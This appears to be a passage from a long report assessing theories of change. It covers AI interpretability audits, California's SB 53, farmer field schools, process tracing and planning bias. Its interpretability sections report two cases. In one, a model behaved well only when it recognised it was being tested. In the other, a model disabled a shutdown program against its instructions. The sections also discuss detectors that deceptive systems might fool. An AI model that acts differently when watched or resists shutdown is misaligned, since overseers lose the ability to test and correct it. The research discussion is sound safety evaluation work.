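In a comment on Nanda's list, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether an audit would lower risk. He argued that if the audit finds nothing wrong, the system would have been safe without it. If it finds a serious danger, the developer can hold the system back, but a competitor may release one that is just as dangerous. The audit then helps only if its evidence convinces most other developers and the extra time is enough to solve the problem. Shah preferred to use interpretability during training, to prevent deception from developing. Nanda was wary of this because training against a detector might produce systems that fool it.

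A year later, Shah added that he had understated the value of audits. Rivals who know that a company audits its systems thoroughly may worry less about what it will release, and so feel less pressure to race. Nanda's group had put a similar argument last.

### Segerie's objections

The strongest criticism of this chain, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, 2023), challenged its first step, arguing that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. Segerie wrote that researchers mostly used it to explain things they had already discovered by watching how a system behaved. If Google DeepMind announced that it had found deception in a language model, he expected that the discovery would most likely have come from typing in questions and reading the answers.

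Segerie also thought that reliable detection of deception was far away. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, had described eight levels of interpretability, and only the top two offered any help against deception. Segerie put the field at level two.

Progress might not be enough anyway, because a part of a network is not dangerous by itself. A part that becomes active when the system sees a gun could belong to a system that plans violence or to one that warns people about weapons. Segerie also quoted Hubinger's point that a system may not be planning any deception at the time of the audit. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, but it would still do something if it were put in one. Similarly, a system might seize an opportunity for power that it had never encountered before, even though an earlier inspection would have found no plan to do so. Finally, Segerie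 warned that understanding AI systems better could help people make them more powerful.

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* defends the field partly by narrowing what its supporters have to prove. Critics like Segerie claim that interpretability would make little difference in the great majority of possible futures, so supporters can answer them with plausible assumptions drawn from today's systems, without ruling out every exception. That is a fair reply to the claim that the field is useless, but donors need a stronger argument because they have to choose between interpretability and other work.

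### What Google DeepMind changed

In late 2025 Nanda, who by then led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, announced that the team had stopped trying to work out everything that happens inside a network and had chosen smaller problems on which it could measure its progress. Introducing his 2025 interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin wrote that the most ambitious vision for the field was "probably dead."

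*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) opens with a successful use of interpretability at Anthropic. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of harmful behavior had dropped to zero. But the model had also become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. Jack Lindsey's team found a pattern in the model's internal activity that was linked to recognizing a test, and subtracted it while the model was running. The model then misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases.

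This is good evidence for the middle of the chain, because a developer used interpretability before a release and found a problem that its ordinary tests had missed. That also counts against Segerie's claim that other methods usually work better. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the chain, because a better measurement does not by itself make a system safe. The technique also only partly stopped the model from recognizing tests, so the true rate might be higher than 8 percent.

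Another of the team's cases supports Segerie's view. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a program that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of math problems, even when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. The researchers were able to investigate whether this was real resistance without looking inside the network. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

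The team openly acknowledged its own mistakes. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a network's activity into simpler pieces that people might be able to understand. The researchers measured how accurately the pieces could be recombined to reproduce the original activity, and their scores improved, but they did not know what score would make the method useful for safety. When they finally tried practical tasks, the results were mixed. They had expected detectors built from the pieces to work better on unfamiliar data, but the detectors mostly did not. The method was good, however, at revealing things that nobody had thought to look for.

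This resembles choosing an indicator because it is available, which Anderson warned community groups against. The researchers could have watched their scores rise for years without learning whether the next step in their theory would work.

In their new procedure, Nanda and colleagues start with a theory of change, pick a problem that must be solved for it to succeed, and turn that problem into a task researchers can attempt on today's systems. They try to learn within about two weeks whether an approach is promising. They also warn that success on a task can be misleading. A detector that catches an AI system only when it writes "I should lie now" might score perfectly on a test but miss every more careful lie.

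In a companion piece, the Google DeepMind team also set a more modest goal than proving a system safe. When a system does something harmful, such as adding a security flaw to important code, the researchers want to find out whether it acted deliberately or was confused. They need evidence about only one event, so their methods don't have to be complete. But somebody has to notice the event first, so this theory is less useful against a system that misbehaves only when nobody can detect it.

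### The argument in 2026

Some critics thought the team was asking too much of science. One argued in the comments that nobody can identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. Newton, the commenter said, could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had worked it out. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had made a similar objection to Segerie in 2023. Nanda and colleagues agreed that some people should follow their curiosity, but thought too many already did because such work is more enjoyable.

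Nanda had been moving away from a single detailed plan for some time. Looking back on his list of 19 arguments, he wrote that it was better to keep several in mind than to reason backward from one "specific and fragile theory of change." Researchers who do this still have a reason to continue if one argument fails, but it becomes harder to say what result would persuade them to stop.

By mid-2026 the pragmatic approach had its own critics. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the approach combines the disadvantages of research aimed at understanding AI systems and research aimed at improving measured results. Looking inside a network takes more resources than studying only its behavior, but researchers now compare the results of the two methods. The projects that survive are those that do better in this comparison, and they may add little to anyone's understanding. The paper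 advises researchers to commit to one aim or the other.

That criticism is too strict, since the Sonnet 4.5 result needed some understanding of the network and produced a measurable improvement. It is more convincing about future systems. If a quick method works today but fails when systems become better at hiding things, researchers may wish they had spent longer on the basic science.

Basic science can produce convincing explanations that are wrong. Several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have therefore learned nothing. Researchers need to test an explanation against alternatives before relying on it to decide whether a system is deceiving people.

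### Campaigning for a law

An audit is useful only if the company acts on the findings, and some organizations want the law to pressure companies to take safety seriously. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers.

Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) claims a share of the credit. The group wrote that the signing concluded a campaign of several years, which it had led with Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, and two other groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. To reduce the risk from AI, the campaign has to work as follows:

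1. Advocacy groups help to develop a bill and win support for it.
2. As a result, a law passes that would otherwise have failed, or a stronger law passes.
3. Companies publish their safety plans and report incidents, and employees speak up about dangers.
4. Officials, researchers or journalists notice a danger in this information and respond.
5. Companies take precautions that they would not have taken otherwise, and the risk falls.

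The California Legislature (2025) named all three groups as the source of the bill in its official analysis, which is solid evidence that they took part. Funders had doubted that the Center for AI Policy influenced legislators' decisions, whereas this bill became law and the groups' role in it is on the public record.

It is harder to say what the law would have looked like without Economic Security California Action. Two other groups also sponsored it and might have succeeded without a third. Wiener had his own reasons to pursue the subject and had already written a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

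A group of experts that Newsom set up after the veto is another likely cause. When Wiener announced major amendments to SB 53 in July 2025, Encode AI (2025) said the amendments drew on this group's recommendations. Economic Security California Action says the same about the rules on transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers. A governor is more likely to sign a bill that follows advice he asked for. The advocates may still deserve some indirect credit, because the campaign for the earlier bill helped bring the issue to his attention.

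Industry support may also have helped. Anthropic backed the bill, according to the California State Assembly, although OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz criticized California's approach. Their opposition makes it less likely that the bill would have passed without its supporters' efforts, but it does not show whose efforts were decisive.

The Senate approved a narrower version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May, six weeks before Wiener announced the amendments on transparency, so that vote doesn't necessarily show overwhelming support for AI safety rules. The Assembly approved the later version by 45 votes to 7 in September.

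Economic Security California Action has good evidence of contribution but almost none of attribution. An evaluator could learn more by asking Wiener's and Newsom's staff what changed their minds, or by tracing a provision the group proposed through the drafts. The group's claim would be much stronger if legislators kept the provision despite objections from companies and their staff said the group's arguments were the reason.

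The campaign could not protect every provision in the earlier drafts. The July draft protected contractors as well as employees who reported dangers. The Assembly's later analysis lists the removal of contractors among several amendments that weakened the bill. Others cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that had caused actual harm. Companies also no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally, and would instead send the state confidential summaries.

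These changes affect the rest of the chain. A near miss can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt, but a company may not have to report it. Outside researchers cannot study risk assessments that only state officials can read. A $1 million penalty is small for the largest AI companies, so the law will have to work mainly through publicity.

The law's supporters expected it to work that way. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, said the law would produce public information that helps people notice threats in time, and that it built on companies' voluntary commitments. Economic Security California Action likewise writes that the law turns promises that leading AI companies had already made into legal requirements.

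This probably made the bill easier to pass, but it also reduces the law's expected effect. The law makes no immediate difference to a company that was already publishing its safety plans. It makes a difference if that company would later have broken its promise, or if a competitor had never promised anything. Measuring the effect would require comparing what companies published before and after the law took effect, including those that had made few commitments.

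The best evidence for the last two links would be a case where a report filed under the law revealed a danger and a company then changed its plans. The sponsors made their claims on the day of the signing, so they could not cite such a case.

### Where the evidence is strongest and weakest

MATS has the best evidence of the three for what happens right after its activities. Many of its alumni work in AI safety, though nobody knows the exact share. Its evidence is weakest on how many of them would have done so anyway and on whether their work lowers the risk. Alumni surveys can't measure the effect on risk, because that depends on whether the research works and whether companies and governments use it.

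For SB 53, the evidence is strong up to the law's passage and much weaker after that. An official record shows that the groups took part, but the governor's experts, Wiener and Anthropic are also plausible causes of its passage. The step with the weakest evidence is from publishing information to changing what companies do. That step may also be the most important, because if companies obeyed the law without changing their plans, the campaign would count as a success but AI would be no safer.

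The best evidence for interpretability comes from a later step in the chain, where Lindsey's team found a problem that Anthropic's ordinary tests had missed. It helped that the researchers worked for the company that built the model, because they had access to the network and did not have to persuade another organization to use their method. MATS and the sponsors of SB 53, by contrast, depend on decisions by companies they do not control. The finding, however, concerns one kind of behavior in one model. The evidence is weakest for the case that worries people most, a much more capable system that hides its intentions from the people who inspect it.

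## Causal links that no evidence could refute

Nobody knows yet whether laws like SB 53 change what AI companies do, but people could find out by comparing the companies' plans before and after the laws. Other causal links can't be tested because nobody has written down what evidence would count against them.

A causal link is *refutable* if the people proposing it have said what would be observed, by when and at what level, if it were false. Suppose the cycling charity predicts that if it gives away its lights in November, at least 60 percent of the bicycles at one junction will have lights on at 6 p.m. on January 31, up from 45 percent. If only 47 percent do, the prediction has failed. Even 63 percent would not prove that the giveaway worked, since the rise could have another cause.

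### How links escape

The simplest way to make a causal link impossible to refute is to set no deadline for it. If a fellowship expects its alumni to shape AI policy "in time", its staff can explain every disappointing year by saying the alumni are still young.

A causal link is also hard to refute when it doesn't specify how much change would count as success. An advocacy group that promises "more support" for a safety bill has kept its promise if one legislator changes her mind. Funders leave out thresholds too. Green-Lowe complained that nobody told him how many bills or meetings would be enough.

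Some outcomes are impossible to observe. A group may claim that its criticism makes AI companies more cautious in private. If a company then behaves well, the group takes credit, and if it behaves badly, the group says the company would otherwise have behaved worse.

People can also propose a new route to the goal after the first one fails. For example, an institute might expect its report to persuade legislators and, when they ignore it, say that the report's real value was in training its young authors. That may be true. Interpretability researchers could do the same many times, because they have at least 19 theories of impact to choose from. Switching routes is legitimate if people record that the first one failed and use the new one to predict something they haven't seen yet. Otherwise, no result can count against the plan.

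Few people deliberately write causal links that no evidence could refute. TASO's *Theory of Change*, a guide for evaluators of programs that widen access to universities, quotes the researcher Craig Valters, who warned that careless discussion may let people "uncover only those assumptions that they are comfortable defending."

### Rewriting one link

Suppose the invented AI policy institute, which briefs twelve legislative staff, writes in a grant application that "policymakers will be better informed." This claim would probably be true in any year.

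The institute can start by specifying that "policymakers" means the twelve staff. "Better informed" should refer to something they need to know, such as which accidents AI companies already have to report. An outside interviewer could ask each of them five factual questions about this. In January, two of the twelve get at least four right. The institute can now claim that at least eight will do so by June 30.

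That claim can fail, but it could also come true because of a newspaper series on AI accidents. So the institute chooses six of the twelve staff by lot to brief in February and leaves the other six until July. The link now reads: "On June 30, at least five of the six briefed staff will answer four of the five questions correctly, and at most two of the six unbriefed staff will." If four in each group pass, the staff have learned something, but the institute has no evidence that its briefing taught them. Twelve people are too few to rule out luck, and the two groups may talk, so the institute would want to repeat the test with another committee.

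The new sentence is a much weaker claim than the old one, because staff can pass a quiz and still draft whatever bill their employer wants. The institute therefore has to write a separate prediction about the bills, a need it could easily avoid noticing while the link was vague.

### A link that failed

Farmer field schools are courses for small-scale farmers in developing countries. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization introduced them in Indonesia in 1989, and 10 to 15 million farmers had attended one by 2008. A group meets weekly in a nearby field for a growing season and compares plots farmed with different methods. The farmers often learn integrated pest management, which involves watching crops closely and spraying less.

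The schools' supporters expected graduates to pass these skills on to their neighbors. This mattered a lot because the schools are expensive. In Bangladesh, by one estimate, they cost more than ten times as much per farmer as ordinary advice through field days and visits.

*Farmer Field Schools for Improving Farming Practices and Farmer Outcomes* (Waddington, Snilstveit and colleagues, 2014) maps the expected causal chain and collects the evidence on each link. The reviewers screened more than 28,000 titles and abstracts and found 92 separate evaluations that compared farmers in the program with others. None had assigned the schools at random, and the reviewers judged only 15 of the 92 reliable enough to guide policy. They also used 20 qualitative evaluations to look for explanations for the results.

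The table shows the average effects the review found, relative to farmers outside the program. Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals, roughly the values that fit the data.

| Outcome | Farmers who attended | Their neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticide use | 23% lower (3% to 39% lower; 8 studies) | 5% lower (36% lower to 39% higher; 5 studies) |
| Yields | 13% higher (4% to 22% higher; 11 studies) | 2% higher (3% lower to 8% higher; 4 studies) |
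| Net revenue | 19% higher (11% to 27% higher; 2 studies) | 9% higher (3% to 15% higher; 2 studies) |

The farmers who attended seem to have benefited, at least in the short term, although the nine-study average in the review's summary table shows a smaller reduction in pesticide use of 17 percent, with an interval that includes no reduction. Waddington and colleagues concluded that skills did not usually spread to the neighbors. The yield figures support this conclusion, since the neighbors' gain was probably well below the participants' average. The pesticide figures are too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. The reviewers had only four weak studies of knowledge, the first step in the chain, and these found no clear improvement. The neighbors' higher revenue is a puzzle that the review charts but does not discuss in its conclusions.

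*Reducing pesticide risks to farming communities* (Settle, Soumaré and colleagues, 2014) points the other way. It compared two cotton-growing areas of Mali over eight years. In one area, about 20 percent of the 4,324 farm households had attended a school, yet the use of hazardous insecticides across the whole area fell by 92.5 percent. If the trained households had used as much insecticide as everyone else, and only they had stopped, the total would have fallen by only about 20 percent. Either the practice spread or something else changed in that area, and with only one area of each kind it is hard to tell which. The review had noted that simple practices, such as spraying less, might spread among cotton growers for a while if the schools picked well-educated farmers.

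3ie argues that economic theory predicted the general failure, because a farmer who gains an advantage has no reason to share it with competitors. The review's qualitative studies suggest instead that the skills are hard to explain in conversation, and that farmers want to see the benefits before they change their methods. In Cameroon and Kenya, simple practices such as pruning and weeding spread more easily than complex ones. This fits the review's explanation better, because if competition were the main reason, farmers would keep the simple ones to themselves too.

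Evidence could refute this link because evaluators could count sprays and weigh harvests in villages with and without a school. According to Waddington and colleagues, an evaluation of Indonesia's national program found no significant effect on graduates or their neighbors and contributed to the World Bank's withdrawal from an international fund for pest management. *Farmer field schools* (Waddington and White, 2014), a shorter summary of the review, reports that the schools worked in pilot projects but not at national scale, partly because enough good teachers were hard to find and train.

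### The argument from a catastrophe nobody has seen

People who want to prevent an AI catastrophe have no harvest to weigh, and this is the basis of a serious argument against their theories of change:

1. People will see the final outcome once at most.
2. They can therefore check only the intermediate outcomes.
3. The tie between the intermediate outcomes and the final one is itself an assumption.
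4. So good intermediate results cannot confirm the plan.

Human extinction could happen only once, and nobody would be left to learn from it. Years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that a plan is working. If a plan cuts the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe rises only from 90 to 95 percent, so nobody could tell after such a decade whether the plan had worked. Smaller accidents are more frequent and more informative, as long as they have the same causes as a catastrophe would.

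Besides checking a plan's own intermediate outcomes, people can study one of its causal links, such as whether accident reports improve safety, in industries where the results are visible. The findings may not apply to AI companies, but they are better than a guess.

The third premise is the strongest, though it doesn't apply to every program. Earlier vaccination programs have shown that vaccines protect people, so doctors don't have to assume it. Nobody has similar evidence that a program prevents AI catastrophes. Developers could still test part of the causal link by training a model to hide a flaw and seeing whether inspectors who don't know about the flaw can find it. They can't yet test whether the same inspection would work on a far more capable system that was trying to deceive them.

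Good intermediate results can confirm a plan in the sense of making its success more likely, but not in the sense of proving that it will work. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that companies adopt a safety method, and a 10 percent chance that the method, once adopted, would prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. The plan's chance of success is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 percent. That chance falls to zero if the companies refuse and rises to 10 percent if they adopt the method. Further evidence of adoption can't raise it above 10 percent, because the only remaining uncertainty is whether the method would prevent the catastrophe.

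The argument is therefore half right, because intermediate results can refute a plan but can't make it more credible than its untested link. Where Muehlhauser's sign uncertainty applies, they provide even less support, since a plan that succeeds at every visible step may still be making things worse.

### Contribution analysis

Evaluators of ordinary programs have a milder version of this problem, since they often cannot run an experiment. John Mayne's *Contribution Analysis* (2008), a short guide published by the agricultural research initiative ILAC, gives four conditions under which an evaluator can reasonably conclude that a program contributed to a result. The program must have a reasoned theory of change that at least some of the main participants accept. Its staff must have carried out the activities, and the expected chain of results must have occurred. The evaluator must also have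 examined the other likely influences and either found them unimportant or acknowledged their contribution.

The evaluator first settles the exact question and how much confidence the decision requires. If the program turns out to be too small to have made much difference, there is little point in continuing. Otherwise, the evaluator draws the theory of change, with the assumptions and risks at each link, and collects the existing evidence. This produces a first "contribution story", which the evaluator examines for weak links. The evaluator then collects new data, mainly on those links, revises the story, and repeats the process if necessary.

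Mayne describes three levels of analysis. At the lowest level, the evaluator confirms only that the program delivered its outputs, which is enough for vaccinations. At the middle level, the evaluator also checks whether the program changed the behavior of the people it worked with directly. If the program persuaded a research organization to adopt a way of working that has proved effective elsewhere, the evaluator may not have to demonstrate the later benefits. At the highest level, the evaluator also measures at least some of the final outcomes.

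Stopping at either of the first two levels is sound only when earlier research has established the remaining links. A funder of AI safety work that stops at the middle level, satisfied that companies have adopted a method, is relying on research that does not exist. Mayne's approach shows exactly where a plan relies on the third premise of the argument about catastrophes, but it does not remove that premise.

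The approach is also biased toward favorable conclusions. Mayne called the last step "Revise and strengthen the contribution story," which suggests the story will survive. He tells evaluators to compare rival theories when people disagree, and he accepts that evidence may require changes to the story. But he gives no rule for how much evidence should lower confidence in it, so a determined author could keep adjusting it.

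### Process tracing, with numbers

Process tracing helps evaluators decide how much each piece of evidence matters. *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation* describes it as a method political scientists have used for decades to infer causes in a single case. The evaluator asks what traces the proposed explanation and its rivals would each have left, then looks for those traces.

CDI's *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns* (2015), a paper on two early uses of the method in Ghana and Tanzania, is named after the tests. A *hoop test* uses evidence that would almost certainly exist if the explanation were true, so failing to find it seriously weakens the explanation, but finding it adds little support. A *smoking-gun test* uses evidence that would hardly ever exist if the explanation were false, so finding it strongly supports the explanation, but failing to find it proves little. A *straw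 in the wind* is weak evidence either way.

Suppose a committee's bill requires AI companies to report near misses, and the AI policy institute says its memo helped put that clause in the bill. Many groups had lobbied for the clause, so an evaluator starts with a 30 percent chance that the institute is right. Before looking at the files, the evaluator writes down how likely two pieces of evidence would be. The estimates for the copied mistake assume that the staff had the memo in time.

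| Evidence | Chance if the memo helped | Chance if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Hoop: the staff had the memo before they wrote the clause | 98% | 60% |
| Smoking gun: the clause repeats a mistake from the memo | 40% | 2% |

In 10,000 hypothetical cases like this one, the memo helped in 3,000 and made no difference in 7,000. The staff had it in time in 2,940 of the cases where it helped and 4,200 of the cases where it did not. If the evaluator finds that the staff had the memo in time, the chance that it helped rises modestly, from 30 percent to 41 percent (2,940 out of 7,140). If the evaluator finds that they did not, the chance falls to 2 percent (60 out of 2,860).

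The evaluator then finds the mistake in the clause. That would happen in 1,176 of the 2,940 cases where the memo helped (40 percent) and in 84 of the 4,200 where it didn't (2 percent), so the chance that the memo helped rises to 1,176 out of 1,260, or 93 percent. If the mistake had not been there, the chance would have dropped from 41 percent back to 30. This calculation is *Bayesian updating*. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the odds after the hoop test are 0.7 to 1 and the likelihood ratio for the mistake is 40 ÷ 2 = 20, so the new odds are 14 to 1.

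The result depends on the estimates in the table. The staff might have already decided on the clause and copied the memo's wording to save time, in which case the mistake would show that they read the memo, but not that it changed the bill. If the evaluator thinks this is common and raises the 2 percent to 20, the final figure falls from 93 percent to 58. Still, a critic can dispute one number instead of the whole story, and the institute can no longer decide afterwards that the evidence it found was the evidence that mattered.

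Process tracing came into aid evaluation through campaigns, where comparison groups are rare. Barbara Befani's 2021 report for EBA, a Swedish body that studies aid, credits Claire Hutchings at the charity Oxfam with pioneering this use. Oxfam's *Effectiveness Review* describes a January 2013 evaluation that used it on a campaign for free health care in Ghana. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017), in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, used the same campaign to demonstrate a version with explicit rules for collecting data and measuring confidence, partly to reduce evaluators' tendency to see what they expect. *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (2016) combines the two approaches in a study of a teaching program and girls' results at school, and finds the combination better than either approach alone.

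### Why foundations seldom ask

*Lost Causal* (Lynn, Stachowiak and Coffman, 2021) argues that foundations rarely use these methods, which are at least a decade old. The three are evaluators who work with foundations, and they base this on two decades of experience, not on a count of evaluations. They see many reports that describe what a foundation paid for and what changed without investigating whether the two are connected. In some, the connection is assumed.

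Lynn and colleagues think foundations settled for description instead of studying causes partly because they have moved on to harder problems, such as political polarization, and now change their strategies as they go. Randomized trials are poorly suited to such work, and many people believe that trials and closely related methods are the only way to study causes. People also assume that causal studies take too long, cover only the past and burden grantees.

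Some of these beliefs are partly true, as Lynn and colleagues admit. An evaluator has to wait for a change before explaining it, and some methods are too slow to guide decisions during a project, but others can be used while the work is under way. Twice a year, Humanity United, a foundation that funds peacebuilding, reviews what has changed and works backward to see whether its grants contributed.

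They also mention a less comfortable reason, which is that a causal study may show that a foundation's theory of change is wrong. The foundation usually chooses the evaluator, the questions and the definition of success, so it can avoid this risk by never asking whether the theory is right.

Winemakers in Brazil sought an official regional name for their wine because they believed it would raise their incomes. After they got the name, their sales and margins went up, but a causal study found that the name had not caused the increase. Efforts to help the producers learn had made them more professional, which improved their wine and raised their incomes. A descriptive report covering only the name and the higher sales would have appeared to confirm the winemakers' theory. Another region that copied only the application for a name might have gained nothing.

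### Nothing to trace

A funder who wants to compare two grants needs to know how much difference each one made, which process tracing cannot show. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a short guide from an environmental research institute, states that the method can explain how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate a project's net effect. In the invented case, the evaluator might be 93 percent sure that the memo helped but not know whether it made the clause only slightly more likely or whether the clause would certainly have failed without it.

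Both approaches also work best on results that have already happened. When the goal is to prevent a catastrophe, success leaves no event to explain. Near misses are the closest substitute. Suppose a safety test finds that a new AI system can help someone design a pathogen, and the company delays its release. An evaluator could read the company's emails and interview its managers, and might establish beyond reasonable doubt that the test caused the delay. But the evaluator could not tell from this evidence whether anyone would have used the system to make the pathogen.

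## Overconfidence about the early steps

A testable prediction can still be too optimistic. Critics of theories of change say planners are especially optimistic about the early steps, those closest to the funded activity. If the critics are right, the whole plan is less likely to succeed than planners think, because later steps depend on the early ones and small errors compound along the chain.

### Multiplying the links

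Suppose the invented AI policy institute's plan has six links. Legislative staff learn about AI accidents, they write a reporting rule into a bill, the legislature passes it, companies report honestly, regulators spot a danger in the reports, and they act before anyone gets hurt. The institute thinks that each link has an 80 percent chance of holding if all the earlier ones have held. The chance that the whole chain holds is the product of these probabilities:

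P(chain) = P(link 1) × P(link 2, given link 1) × ... × P(link 6, given links 1 to 5) = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

Each probability being multiplied should assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. The legislature might have a 10 percent chance of passing a reporting rule in an ordinary year, but that figure includes years when nobody has drafted one. Once the rule is in a bill, the chance could be 80 percent, so the calculation should use 80 percent.

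A second route to the goal raises the chance of reaching it. If another group has its own six-link plan with the same odds, and the two plans succeed or fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.738 × 0.738, or 0.54. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 0.46.

Slight optimism about each link can make the estimate for the whole plan much too high. If the institute gives every link an 80 percent chance but the real figure is 70, the whole plan's chance of working is 12 percent rather than 26, less than half what the institute thinks.

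Early and late steps count equally when the probabilities are multiplied. Raising any one of the six links from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the overall probability to 0.29. The reasons to worry more about early steps are practical.

Several routes often share the same early steps. Ten independent chains like the institute's would have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success. But if all ten begin with the same link, such as legislative staff being willing to listen to outsiders, the chance is only 78 percent. No number of extra routes could raise it above 80 percent, because they all fail if the staff won't listen.

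Early steps are also usually the easiest to test. The institute can find out within a month whether staff come to a briefing, but it can't observe whether companies obey a law until one passes. The exceptions are later links that researchers can already study in other industries.

### Why long chains look likely

People tend to get this multiplication wrong when they judge a chain as a whole. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between bets on a single event and bets on a series of events. In the bets that Tversky and Kahneman describe in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), a player could win by drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or by drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, returning the marble each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although that bet had a 48 percent (0.9⁷)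 chance of winning.

They made the opposite mistake when they needed only one success in seven tries. The chance of drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that is 10 percent red is 52 percent, but most people preferred the single draw with a 50 percent chance. In both cases, their judgment stayed too close to the probability of success on one draw. Tversky and Kahneman thought this bias makes planners too optimistic about projects that need a series of successes.

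Because 48 and 50 percent are so close, these choices show only the direction of the error. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, measured its size. Twenty-nine students, most of whom had taken a statistics course, watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes. They estimated the chance of drawing a certain kind of marble from one box, or certain kinds from two boxes at once. Their estimates for one box were 3 to 4 percentage points too high on average. For two boxes they were 17 to 18 points too high, and more experience with the boxes did not reduce the error.

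Most of the students seemed to take a weighted average of the two probabilities instead of multiplying them. An average can never be lower than the smaller number, so someone who judged the institute's plan this way would give six 80 percent links an 80 percent chance of all holding. In a second experiment, Nilsson and colleagues provided memory aids for the separate probabilities, and the overestimation shrank, which is a good reason to write a probability beside every arrow in a theory of change.

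Marbles are a simplified case because one draw does not affect the next. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom (1981) tested events with and without causal links and concluded that people use different strategies in different situations. A planner's error may therefore be larger or smaller than 17 points.

Studies of the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take, are closer to real plans. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students' best guesses averaged 34 days, but they took 56 on average. Even their estimates of how long it would take if everything went as badly as it could averaged 49 days. About 30 percent finished by the date they had thought most likely.

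A later experiment in the same paper suggests a remedy. The students' optimism disappeared when the researchers had them recall how long similar tasks had taken and explain how that experience applied to the new task. Recalling past tasks without making that connection was not enough. For a theory of change, this means asking how often similar groups have managed the same step and how long they took.

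These experiments show that people overestimate the chance that a whole chain of steps will succeed and underestimate delays. None of them compared early steps with late ones, but a delay matters most at an early step because every later step has to wait.

### Rossi's iron law

Planners can also check their hopes against the results of real programs. In *The Iron Law of Evaluation and Other Metallic Rules* (1987), Peter Rossi, who had helped develop theory-driven evaluation, proposed an "iron law" that the expected net impact of any large social program is zero. He also proposed a "stainless steel law" that better-designed evaluations are more likely to find no impact.

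Later counts of randomized trials partly support him. In 2013 the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, an American nonprofit, reviewed trials commissioned by the Institute of Education Sciences, the US government's education research agency. Of the 90 programs and practices tested, 11 (12 percent) had positive effects, and the other 79 had weak effects or none.

If each link in a six-link chain has about a 70 percent chance of succeeding, the whole chain has about a 12 percent chance. Each of those 79 programs could therefore have looked reasonable at every step to the people who designed it.

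The law is too strong if taken literally. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019), in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs Are Often Uninformative*, examined 141 trials commissioned by two education bodies in the UK and the US. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations, which is small but above zero. The trials were imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals about 0.30 standard deviations wide on average, so many of them could not distinguish a useful program from a useless one. A trial that finds no clear effect is therefore weaker evidence of failure than a simple count of such trials suggests.

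Even so, the counts provide a starting point. Someone who gives a new school program an 80 percent chance of success should be able to explain why it is so much more promising than the other 90 programs.

### The Gates Foundation's teaching program

The Gates Foundation's Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching had far more money than most of those programs. Three school districts and four organizations that run charter schools (publicly funded but independently managed) took part from 2009 to 2016. The program spent $597 million, including $237 million from the foundation, according to *Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching Enhanced How Teachers Are Evaluated* by Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues (2019). The RAND Corporation and the American Institutes for Research, where they worked, evaluated the program. Education Next's *The Gates Effective Teaching Initiative Fails to Improve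 Student Outcomes* reports RAND's estimate that staff time for rating teachers cost about $73 million in a single school year.

The foundation had a clear theory of change, which *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Stecher, Garet and colleagues, 2016) reproduces as a diagram. Schools would first develop a good measure of teaching from classroom observations and students' progress. They would use it to hire, place and dismiss teachers, choose their training, and decide their pay and promotion. Teaching would improve, low-income minority students would get more of the best teachers, and more students would do well, graduate and go to college.

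| Link | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|
| Schools develop a measure of teaching | All seven sites did, and most teachers thought it was valid |
| The measure identifies weak teachers | Nearly all teachers were "effective"; by the end, most sites rated only 1 to 2 percent ineffective |
| Schools hire better teachers, keep good ones and lose weak ones | Weak teachers became more likely to leave, but good ones no more likely to stay; little evidence of better hiring |
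| Training addresses each teacher's weaknesses | Sites struggled to arrange this and generally did not check whether training improved teaching |
| Pay encourages better teaching | All sites paid more for good ratings; 24 to 72 percent of teachers, depending on the site, said the pay system motivated them to improve |
| Teaching improves, and low-income minority students get better teachers | Little evidence of either |
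| Students learn more, and more of them graduate | Mostly no clear difference from similar schools |

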